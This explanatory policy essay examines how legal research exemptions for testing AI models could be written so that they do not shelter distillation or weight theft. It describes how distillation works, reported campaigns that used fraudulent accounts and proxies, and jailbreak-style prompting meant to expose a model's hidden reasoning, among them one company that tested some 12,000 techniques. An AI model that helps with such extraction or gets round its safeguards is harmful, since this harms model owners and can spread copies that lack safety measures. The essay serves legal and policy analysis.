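# Preventing research exemptions for AI models from sheltering distillation or weight theft

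## Distillation, weight theft and research exemptions: the basics

A research exemption is a legal rule that permits, for research, conduct that would otherwise be unlawful. Security researchers in the United States already have a form of this exemption. Under certain conditions, they may break a digital lock to look for flaws in the software behind it. People who test AI models for safety want a similar rule, and they want it more urgently now that the US Congress is considering bills to strengthen protection for the models. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes the newest of these bills.

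Anyone who can pass for a tester may be able to use a research exemption. A rival company that copies a model's abilities could claim to be doing research, and so could a state-backed group that steals the model itself. Conditions on the exemption are meant to exclude such groups, but how well the conditions work depends on what copying a model involves, technically and legally.

### Weights and outputs

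A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a finished model as two files: a small one describing the architecture and a much larger one containing the weights. An automated training process sets the weights by running the model over huge quantities of text and adjusting them a little at a time to improve its predictions. Henderson and Lemley (2025) write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers have a good deal of control over how the model behaves but very little over any single weight.

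Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and change it. Henderson and Lemley write that nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent harmful changes once the weights are public. Some developers publish their weights anyway, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send prompts and receive text, called outputs, through a website or a programming interface (API).

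There are two ways to copy a closed model. Weight exfiltration means copying the weights file out of the owner's systems, which takes a break-in or an insider. Distillation requires only the model's outputs, which any customer can get.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Bucilua and colleagues introduced it as a way to compress a large model into a small one. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues recast it as training the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the possible answers, which carry more information than its final answer alone. That method requires access to those probabilities. With a closed model, people have only its text to work from, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard approach as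 training the student on the teacher's responses or, more recently, on its written-out reasoning as well.

To distill a model, someone chooses a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves each answer with its prompt. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, writes the result as a set of pairs (x, T(x)), where T(x) is the teacher's answer to prompt x. Training then adjusts the student, often an open model that already works fairly well, to minimize the sum of −log p(y | x) over these pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability that the student would produce the teacher's answer y given the prompt x. This penalty is large when the student would almost never have written the answer, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes more likely. Hasan left the student's original weights unchanged and trained only a small add-on, a method called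 LoRA, which keeps the cost down. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, followed much the same steps with 10,000 prompts and then, as is usual, tested the student on questions outside the training set.

Distillation produces an approximation of the teacher model. Hasan scored how close in meaning the student's answers were to the teacher's, and the score rose from 0.788 to 0.862 for one pair of models and from 0.814 to 0.874 for another. Hasan also had a third model judge which of two answers came from the teacher, and measured its advantage over a coin flip, so that a judge who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.10. Distillation cut the judge's advantage from 0.158 to 0.081 for the first pair, though the student still differed from its teacher in style and formatting, on technical questions and on slightly altered prompts. Hasan used small models and a small budget, so these results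 are a poor guide to how close a well-funded laboratory could get.

A thief who takes the weights file has the model itself. The thief can also look inside it, and so can use the more informative 2015 method to distil a smaller version. A distiller ends up with a different model, with its own weights, that behaves somewhat like the teacher on the sorts of prompts the distiller collected. How much the student gains depends partly on the number of outputs and partly on computing power, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The brief also warns that a student can pick up a teacher's abilities without its safety measures. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks "theft" is the wrong word for distillation, because a distiller never enters the developer's internal systems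 and the model remains a black box.

Distillation can be legitimate. Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distil companies' models for research. The concern is adversarial distillation, which is done without the model owner's permission and usually breaches its terms of service. US companies have reported large adversarial distillation campaigns. The bills in Congress use the term "model extraction attack". Model extraction is the broader term for recovering a model's abilities or internal details by querying it.

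### One table, two uses

Suppose a university group runs a safety evaluation to test whether the reasoning that a closed model writes out supports its answers. This matters for safety because people who supervise such models often rely on reading that reasoning. The group has the model work through a thousand hard maths and science problems and saves each question, reasoning and answer as a row in a table. Two graders mark every row and find, say, that the reasoning does not lead to the answer in 140 of them. The group publishes that figure with some examples.

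If a programmer at a rival company had the same table, they could skip the grading and load the columns into a training script, with the question as input and the reasoning and answer as the text for the student model to imitate. Training would take about half an hour and give the company a better model.

Half an hour of training is realistic. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) put 59,029 questions to one of Google's Gemini models, kept the reasoning and answers, and chose 1,000 of them. Training an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on the 30 problems of a 2024 American maths competition rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% with a trick that makes the model reason for longer. Gemini scored 60%. The choice of questions mattered, as training on a thousand picked at random gave far worse results. A tester's table made for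 other purposes would therefore probably teach a student model less. Correctness mattered surprisingly little, as the grader passed only 53.6% of the 1,000 chosen answers.

Nothing in the table shows which of the two uses it is for. The provider has a record of the questions and answers but cannot see what anyone does with the answers afterwards, and Jiang notes that a query for distillation looks like any other when it arrives. The Frontier Model Forum notes that copiers ask a model to reason step by step, criticise a chain of reasoning or explain how it grades other models' work, and that each of these requests also has benign uses. If the university group publishes the table so that others can check the grading, the rival can get it without sending any prompts.

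Muennighoff's group is also hard to classify as either testers or copiers. Like the rival's programmer, they trained a model on a closed competitor's outputs, but they were academics who published their data, code and weights so that others could learn from the result.

### What protects a closed model today

Trade secret law prohibits obtaining valuable information by improper means if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a guarded server seem to qualify, and *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on European law, counts them among a developer's secrets, along with model architecture and the selection of training data. Protection is less clear for outputs, because the law allows reverse engineering, which means starting with a lawfully obtained product and working back to its secrets. The US Supreme Court treated this as a fair way to learn secrets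 in *Kewanee Oil* (1974), and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes it from "improper means", as Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* explains. The EU's directive on trade secrets also allows it, unless a contract restricts it.

It is unsettled whether mass prompting is a form of reverse engineering. Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim against distillers is very unlikely to succeed under current law, because anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs. That view would change if distillers were getting something customers cannot, such as a model's full hidden reasoning. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing argument that a customer who accepts a ban on copying and then extracts outputs in bulk is no longer like an outsider taking apart a product bought in a shop. The answer depends mainly on how much weight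 the contract carries, which the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law lists among the questions courts have yet to settle. When *The New York Times* asked in June 2026 whether distillation is illegal, the trade secret litigator Sarah Tishler said it was not clear, in a passage reproduced in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

AI companies restrict distillation most explicitly in their contracts. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's contain similar limits. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract the real battleground for this reason. But contracts offer weak protection. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its terms for damages or an injunction; companies had only suspended some accounts.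 Copyright law may override state contract claims of this type, and damages would be hard to prove. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it would not bind a rival who simply downloads the university group's table.

The main US computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. It plainly covers an outsider who breaks into a company's network and takes the weights. When Park and Albert (2020) wrote *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, courts disagreed on whether breaking a website's terms could violate the statute. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that a person with lawful access to a system does not violate it merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Distillation through a normal account therefore probably falls outside it. Sokhansanj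 argues that distillers who come back under false names after a company has cut them off are in a much worse position, since they are getting around a barrier. Under *Van Buren*, an employee who copies a weights file that their job already lets them access may not have violated the statute either, in which case the case would have to be brought under trade secret law.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing digital locks, meaning technical measures such as encryption or passwords that control access to a copyrighted work. It applies here only if the lock protects a copyrighted work, and model outputs generally have no copyright because they have no human author. Henderson and Lemley report that the US Copyright Office has also concluded that getting past a model's safety guardrails is not circumvention under section 1201.

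Whether copyright protects model weights is an open question. Henderson and Lemley think it doesn't in most cases, because an automated process sets the values and because the numbers are functional, more like a procedure than a piece of writing. The best counterargument is that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, is infringement even though no human can read it. They answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. That seems right, but it is an argument by two scholars, not a court ruling. Europe has a separate database right, which the United States lacks, and Wolters Kluwer raises the possibility that it covers weights. If weights have no copyright, section 1201 does little to protect them, however strong the digital lock.

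### What an exemption would lift

Together, these rules clearly cover people who break in, but their application to people who distil is uncertain. Testers would seem to have little to fear, because a researcher who opens an account, sends prompts and grades the answers risks at most a weak contract claim.

In practice, researchers fear losing access and not knowing what is allowed. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that companies' terms and how they enforce them discourage good-faith testing. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, add that companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws. Terms also differ between companies in ways that are hard to plan around. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) gives the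 example of Anthropic's restriction on deceptive techniques, which leaves psychologists unsure whether they may run experiments that involve deceiving participants, a common practice in their field. A suspended tester who opens a second account under another name to finish a study is doing what, according to Sokhansanj, makes distillers most legally vulnerable.

An exemption could be a statute that bars certain lawsuits and prosecutions over research, or a safe harbour, which is a promise in law or company policy not to pursue people who keep to stated conditions. Depending on its breadth, it might shield researchers from liability under contract terms, the anti-hacking statute, trade secret law and the ban on bypassing digital locks, as well as any new offence of model extraction that Congress creates. It might also forbid companies to close a tester's account. The Center for Cybersecurity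 Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that AI researchers still lack a clear safe harbour under existing statutes, and that breaking encryption for non-security AI research probably remains illegal.

The argument for a research exemption is that outsiders need to be able to check AI companies' safety claims. Developers advertise their models as safe based on internal tests, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that neither the government nor independent researchers can confirm the results. The companies do not publish evaluations that others could repeat, and to test the models themselves, outsiders need accounts that the companies can restrict.

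### Two errors

Any condition on a research exemption can go wrong in two ways. It can protect someone who falsely claims to be doing research as cover for copying a model. It can also exclude an honest tester who is trying to learn how a model behaves but fails the condition, cannot prove meeting it, or gives up because there is too much paperwork.

A rule that no one may keep more than 500 outputs would have blocked Muennighoff's thousand examples, but it would also stop the university group, whose study needs all thousand rows. A rule that let anyone keep any number of outputs for research would allow both the university group and the rival's programmer. Tightening a condition usually prevents some misuse but blocks some legitimate research, and a good condition prevents more of the first than it blocks of the second.

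The two errors also harm different people. When an exemption shelters a copier, the model's owner loses, and the public may too if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. The owner may discover the loss, since it has lawyers and a strong reason to look. The harm from excluding a tester is a flaw that nobody finds. Park and Albert observe that universities and other employers tend to avoid legal risk even where the research is probably lawful and a lawsuit is unlikely. Projects that cautious lawyers stop for this reason aren't included in any count of people the rule excluded.

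## What a false research claim would gain, and for whom

The harm a false research claim can do depends on what the exemption grants and what the person making the claim lacks. An engineer who already works with a model's weights doesn't need permission to access them, but would badly want a legal defense if caught stealing them. A foreign intelligence officer needs access and cares little about having a defense in an American court.

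### Four kinds of exemption

A research defence helps someone whom a company has already sued. The defendant wins if the court agrees that the copying was research, but still has to pay lawyers and may wait years for a ruling.

Protection from prosecution does not prevent private lawsuits. The US Justice Department has offered this kind of protection since 2022, directing federal prosecutors not to use the anti-hacking statute against good-faith security research.

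An AI company that protects researchers from account bans must leave their accounts open even when their prompts break its normal rules. Longpre and colleagues call this protection a technical safe harbour and ask companies to offer it together with a legal one.

A right of access is the most generous of the four. It entitles a researcher to use a model, perhaps with privileges that ordinary customers don't have, such as higher usage limits, weaker safety filters or the full text of the model's reasoning.

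Roughly, each would be worth this much to a copier who made a false claim:

| | Defence in court | Protection from prosecution | Protection from account bans | Right of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rival | Some now, a lot if Congress bans extraction | Little | A lot | Some |
| Foreign company | Little, unless it has US assets | Little | A lot | A lot |
| State service | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Some, through a front | A lot, through a front |
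| Insider | A lot | A lot | Nothing | Nothing |

### Domestic rivals

A US company that distils a competitor's model has offices, bank accounts and customers in the United States, so a court can make it pay. This gives the company a reason to want a defence in court, but for now that defence is less valuable than one would expect, because the contract claim against the company is weak and, after *Van Buren*, criminal charges are unlikely.

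The rival does risk losing its account. Suspension is the penalty AI companies use in practice, and they can impose it without going to court. A rule against suspending researchers would remove that penalty and leave the companies with only lawsuits, which they have so far been unwilling to bring.

The main bill in Congress would give an American company little reason to make a false research claim. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026. According to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from IAPS, a policy institute that wants a stronger bill, the Act targets foreign "entities of concern" and does not classify extraction as trade secret theft. A purely American start-up that distilled Claude would fall outside it, with or without a research exemption. Under a general ban on extraction, a domestic rival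 would have more use for a defence in court than almost anyone.

### The Chinese campaigns

The best-documented copiers are Chinese companies. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. When Anthropic closed an account, the service opened another. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of unrelated customers.

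DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which gave DeepSeek a grader for training its own model. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were mainly about coding, data analysis, using tools and operating a computer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax's campaign had over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and tool use, and Anthropic detected it while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

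The numbers have grown since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report, has these figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Some of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Two pools of fraudulent accounts, one of nearly 5,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude |
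| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its users' conversations through proxies |

Two more companies had little need for their own accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the data that passes through it.

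These counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject. The US government has made much the same accusation. In a memorandum to federal agencies on April 23, 2026, known as NSTM-4, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies, as Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026) notes. In a post the same day, he described the use of tens of thousands of proxies and of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules. The memo commits the administration to share what it knows with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and look for ways to hold the foreign actors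 accountable. Kratsios also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses and that the copies do not fully match the originals.

In September the government did name companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Some of its details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

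### Did any of them claim to be doing research?

Neither Anthropic nor the government says that any of these companies told a provider it was doing research. The proxy services posed as ordinary customers, using false identities, stolen cards and stolen login keys. This made sense for anyone trying to copy a model, since ordinary accounts were easy to get and a research application invites questions.

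Anthropic wrote in its February post that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the pathways "most commonly exploited" for setting up fraudulent accounts. It gave no numbers and did not link the fraudulent accounts to a particular company. So people have probably posed as researchers to get access to Claude, but there is no public evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba did.

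False research claims may become more tempting as ordinary access gets harder. Anthropic now requires some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. If a research programme had looser checks, the proxy services would have a reason to use it instead.

### Companies that US courts can't reach

A company beyond the reach of US courts would generally gain little from a legal defence and a lot from access. Alibaba, however, could also benefit from a defence, because a US court can take money from it. In a letter to US lawmakers, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic pointed out that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and has business operations in the United States. US courts can also reach any American reseller or data vendor that helps a foreign distiller, and these middlemen might make the research claim on the distiller's behalf.

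A legal exemption could also help a company contest sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes a July 2026 post in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be an option when covert distillation attacks "cross the line into IP theft". If Congress had declared distillation for research lawful, a Chinese company could argue that it had never crossed that line. Protection from prosecution would be less useful, because few criminal rules apply to distillation. Osmonbekov notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) that even export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

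Alibaba made 151 million exchanges without any right of access, so a right to that access would only have saved it money and trouble. Protection from bans would have saved it more, but bans did not stop the campaign either. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic moved to the second.

Access is worth much more if it includes things that fake accounts can't get. Claude normally shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and distillers have tried to get around this. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which exposed the reasoning, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model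 and to another American company's model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

Safety researchers have good reasons to ask for full reasoning and relaxed filters. A university group checking whether a model's reasoning supports its answers needs the full reasoning, since a summary could hide the gap they are looking for. A right of access for these researchers would also give an impostor the outputs that distillers have tried hardest to extract.

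### State services

An intelligence service gains almost nothing from legal protection. Its officers work from their own country, where their government protects them, and they don't expect to appear in an American court. If the service wants a model's weights, it will try to break in or recruit an insider, and only a very badly written research exemption would cover either.

Access is different, because a state service can send a real university or a plausible company to ask for it. In its September report, Anthropic described scientists at state-linked laboratories, in countries it does not serve, who used Claude through resellers for work on dangerous viruses and toxins. It did not accuse them of intending harm. In a separate 30-day check of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These people could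 truthfully have called themselves researchers. A condition that tests only whether the applicant is really doing research would let them in, which the drafters may or may not want.

The same report gives a clear example of research used as a cover story, though not for distillation. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude draft emails to foreign suppliers that presented the buyer as the foreign outreach office of an unnamed research organisation. The goods were for Russian customers, and the manager described the arrangement in briefings as a way round European trade controls.

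### Insiders

An employee who works on a model has no use for a right of access or protection from account bans. But legal protection would help insiders more than anyone else, because they usually live within the court's jurisdiction.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the best-known case. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. His job gave him access to the material. In the same period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and was founding another. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. They described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers, so he stole trade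 secrets but not model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the trial judge threw out part of the verdict but left the trade secret counts in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and held that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

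Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he never claimed to be doing research. A more careful insider might copy a weights file and, if caught, claim to have been testing for dangerous abilities that the company was hiding. If an exemption covered such testing, the case would depend on the insider's motives. The espionage counts against Ding also depended on motive, and they failed even though the jury had seen his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach international standards in computing power.

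### When people have misused the research label

People in computer security have more experience with false research claims. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and criminals have a reason to pass off a break-in as a bug report.

In 2016 two hackers used stolen passwords to get into Uber's code repository, found a key there to its cloud storage and downloaded data on 57 million riders and drivers. When they demanded a six-figure payment, Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber over an earlier breach at the time. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025, rejecting the argument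 that the agreements had authorised the break-in after the fact.

Unusually, the victim in the Uber case applied the false label itself. An AI company whose weights were stolen might be tempted to do the same, since a "research incident" sounds much better to regulators and investors than a theft.

The dispute between Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, and CertiK, a security firm, is harder to judge. In June 2024 a researcher told Kraken about a flaw that let users credit their accounts with money they had never deposited. Nick Percoco, Kraken's security chief, said the researcher had proved the flaw with a $4 credit, enough to earn a bounty, but that two connected accounts had withdrawn nearly $3 million. When Kraken asked for the money back, the researchers first wanted Kraken to estimate how much the flaw could have cost, which Percoco called extortion. CertiK then identified itself as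 the firm involved. It said that it had been testing whether large withdrawals would set off Kraken's alarms, that they had not done so for several days, and that Kraken had threatened CertiK employees. CertiK returned the money.

CertiK was a real security firm that had found and reported a real flaw, so checking its identity would have revealed no problem. The problem was how much money it took. A distiller could similarly run a genuine safety study but collect a million answers when a thousand would be enough.

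Anthropic's September report describes a case from this year in which a hacker with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the hacker had also broken into and extorted. This is the hacker's own account, but the scheme takes little effort to try.

### Is distillation wrong in the first place?

If distilling a competitor's model is ordinary competition, a rival that lies about doing research gains nothing the law should have denied it. Henderson and Lemley come close to this view. They argue that courts have good reasons not to enforce many of the restrictions in AI companies' terms, because the restrictions discourage honest research, limit competition and create a kind of private copyright where none should exist. They think clauses against building competing models are among the least likely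 to be enforceable. They admit that developers would lose a tool against harmful uses, but they would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid.

China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry has a stake in the dispute, but the charge has some force, because American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic has itself settled a copyright claim, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes. Newsday reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, built a recent product on a Moonshot model, but this is a weaker example because Moonshot had released that model openly for others to use.

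American industry groups object to H.R. 8283 on more practical grounds. They worry about the burden of compliance, especially for cloud providers, who would have to screen their customers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports the bill, accepts that these concerns are legitimate.

People who see distillation as a security threat reply that the Chinese companies, unlike ordinary competitors, used stolen cards and false names to get a product the seller had refused to sell them. The copies also lack the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training examples contained little on those subjects.

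The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation also undermines US limits on chip exports, because the distiller gets results that would otherwise take scarce computing power. It points out that the Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

Much of this reply concerns fraud and China, so it has little force against an American start-up that distils under its own name, and Henderson and Lemley have the better argument there. For the Chinese companies, the main disagreement is over how much distillation helps them. The think tank cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1 model learned from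 an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. But token counts don't measure how much ability a model gained, and the think tank concedes that a proper measurement would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The agencies that issued the September advisory were sure that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Just Security's article had found in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central it was to any one of them.

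A legislator can write parts of an exemption without settling this. It can exclude weight theft, which nobody on either side defends. It could also exclude anyone who lied about their identity to get access. That would rule out most of the campaigns Anthropic has described, but not SenseTime's purchase of transcripts or a start-up that distils under its own name. It would be most likely to hurt suspended testers who have opened a second account under another name.

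## The conditions in security-research exemptions

Anyone drafting a research exemption for AI models will probably start from the rules that already protect security researchers. The United States has four. Congress wrote two of them in 1998 as permanent exceptions to section 1201's ban on bypassing digital locks. Subsection (g) covers encryption research, and subsection (j) covers security testing. The third is a temporary exemption for good-faith security research. The Librarian of Congress can add such exemptions every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The fourth is the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, which directs prosecutors but does not change the law.

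The copyright rules assume that the researcher physically has a product, such as a disc, a car or a voting machine, and wants to access the software inside it. Someone testing a closed AI model has only an account, so some of the conditions make little sense for AI, and others become much harsher than their drafters intended.

### Encryption research

Under section 1201(g), a researcher may break the encryption on a published work to find and analyse flaws in the encryption. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, which excludes anyone working on a stolen one. Breaking the encryption must be necessary for the research, and the researcher must have made a good-faith effort to get permission beforehand, though the owner doesn't have to agree. The act must also not infringe copyright or violate any other law, including the anti-hacking statute, which excludes people who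 broke into a computer to get the file.

A court then considers whether the researcher spread the findings in a way likely to advance knowledge of encryption or in a way that helps people infringe copyright or breach security. It also considers whether the researcher is studying, working or experienced in the field, which counts against amateurs. The last factor is whether, and how soon, the researcher gave the findings to the copyright owner. A researcher can fail on one of these factors and still qualify, but can't be sure how a court will weigh them all.

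The definition of encryption research would be dangerous to copy into an exemption for AI research. It includes work done to help develop encryption products, so a company may break a competitor's encryption to improve its own. If Congress replaced "encryption" with "AI" in that definition, a rival that distilled Claude to build a better model could truthfully claim the exemption.

### Security testing

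Section 1201(j) covers gaining access to a computer, system or network solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, with the permission of its owner or operator. "Solely" excludes anyone with a second purpose, such as copying the software. The permission clause excludes uninvited testers, but people who buy a device own it and can therefore give themselves permission to test it.

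A closed model runs on its provider's computers, so only the provider could authorise a test. Requiring its authorisation would stop most false claims, since the provider would check applicants itself, but it would also leave the testers a company least wants without protection.

As with encryption research, the testing must not infringe copyright or break another law. A court also considers two factors. The first is whether the tester used the findings solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer. This factor counts against someone who sells a flaw to a third party, and perhaps against someone who only publishes it. The second is whether the tester used and stored the findings in a way that doesn't help others infringe copyright, invade privacy or breach security, so a tester can lose the exemption through carelessness as well as dishonesty. Under an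 AI version of the second factor, the university group that posted its thousand rows online could lose protection because a rival had downloaded them.

### The temporary exemption

People who ask for an AI equivalent usually have in mind the Librarian's exemption at 37 CFR 201.40(b)(18). It requires researchers to work on a device they lawfully acquired or on a system whose owner or operator has given permission. This excludes stolen devices and servers they have no permission to test. They must also bypass the lock solely for good-faith security research, which means testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. This excludes piracy and honest research on other subjects.

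Researchers must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, so they may not crash a working hospital's network to demonstrate a flaw. They must use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that type of device or its users, which excludes extortion and selling flaws to criminals. Finally, they must not use or keep the information in a way that facilitates copyright infringement, such as by publishing a ready-made tool for pirates.

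Researchers must bypass the lock solely for research, but they need only use the resulting information *primarily* for security or safety. This lets a security company advertise its discoveries. An AI company could exploit the difference by running a real safety study on a competitor's model and later training its own model on the same outputs. It would say it collected the outputs only for research and that training was a secondary use. The ban on facilitating copyright infringement wouldn't prevent this, because model outputs generally have no copyright. A drafter would have to replace it with a ban on using the outputs to train a competing model.

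### How the exemption became looser

The exemption began in 2015 with a much broader request. In their *Long Comment Regarding a Proposed Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. 1201*, five computer science professors, including Bellovin and Blaze, asked for permission to bypass locks on any programs, databases and devices in order to find, disclose and fix flaws. Opponents worried that the rule, which had no list of products, would cover power plants and air traffic control as well as toasters. Federal agencies also had concerns, including the Environmental Protection Agency, which feared that access to car software would help owners defeat emission controls.

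The security company Rapid7 welcomed the resulting rule in *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015), but the Librarian had granted much less than the professors wanted. The rule covered consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles and medical implants that patients were not using. Researchers had to work in a "controlled environment" and could not violate "any applicable law". For everything except voting machines, they also had to wait a year, which gave the agencies time to prepare. When the wait ended, CircleID (2016) described the exemption as covering devices designed mainly for individual consumers.

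The Librarian dropped the product list in 2018. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2018) had argued that harmful flaws can turn up in any product, and that if researchers who found one in a new type of device had to wait for the next three-year review, "the damage will already be done". Felten and Halderman, two of the professors behind the original request, blamed the harm to research on the exemption's own limits as well as on the ban on bypassing locks. A University of Colorado law clinic, TLPC, represented them, and its *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* describes the changes.

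The Librarian of Congress removed the word "controlled" at the same time. According to Rapid7 (2018), the Librarian wanted to end doubt about what counted as controlled and to let researchers test in live conditions. The environment still had to be safe, and Rapid7 noted that disabling a car on a highway would break the rule.

The "any applicable law" condition lasted until 2021. Researchers disliked it because it turned a small violation of an unrelated law into a violation of section 1201, which can carry much heavier penalties. It also made the exemption depend on the anti-hacking statute, whose meaning was uncertain before *Van Buren*. The best argument for keeping the condition was that removing it might look like permission to break other laws. To address this, the Librarian replaced the condition with a warning that researchers who qualify may still be liable under other laws, and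 that the exemption is no defence.

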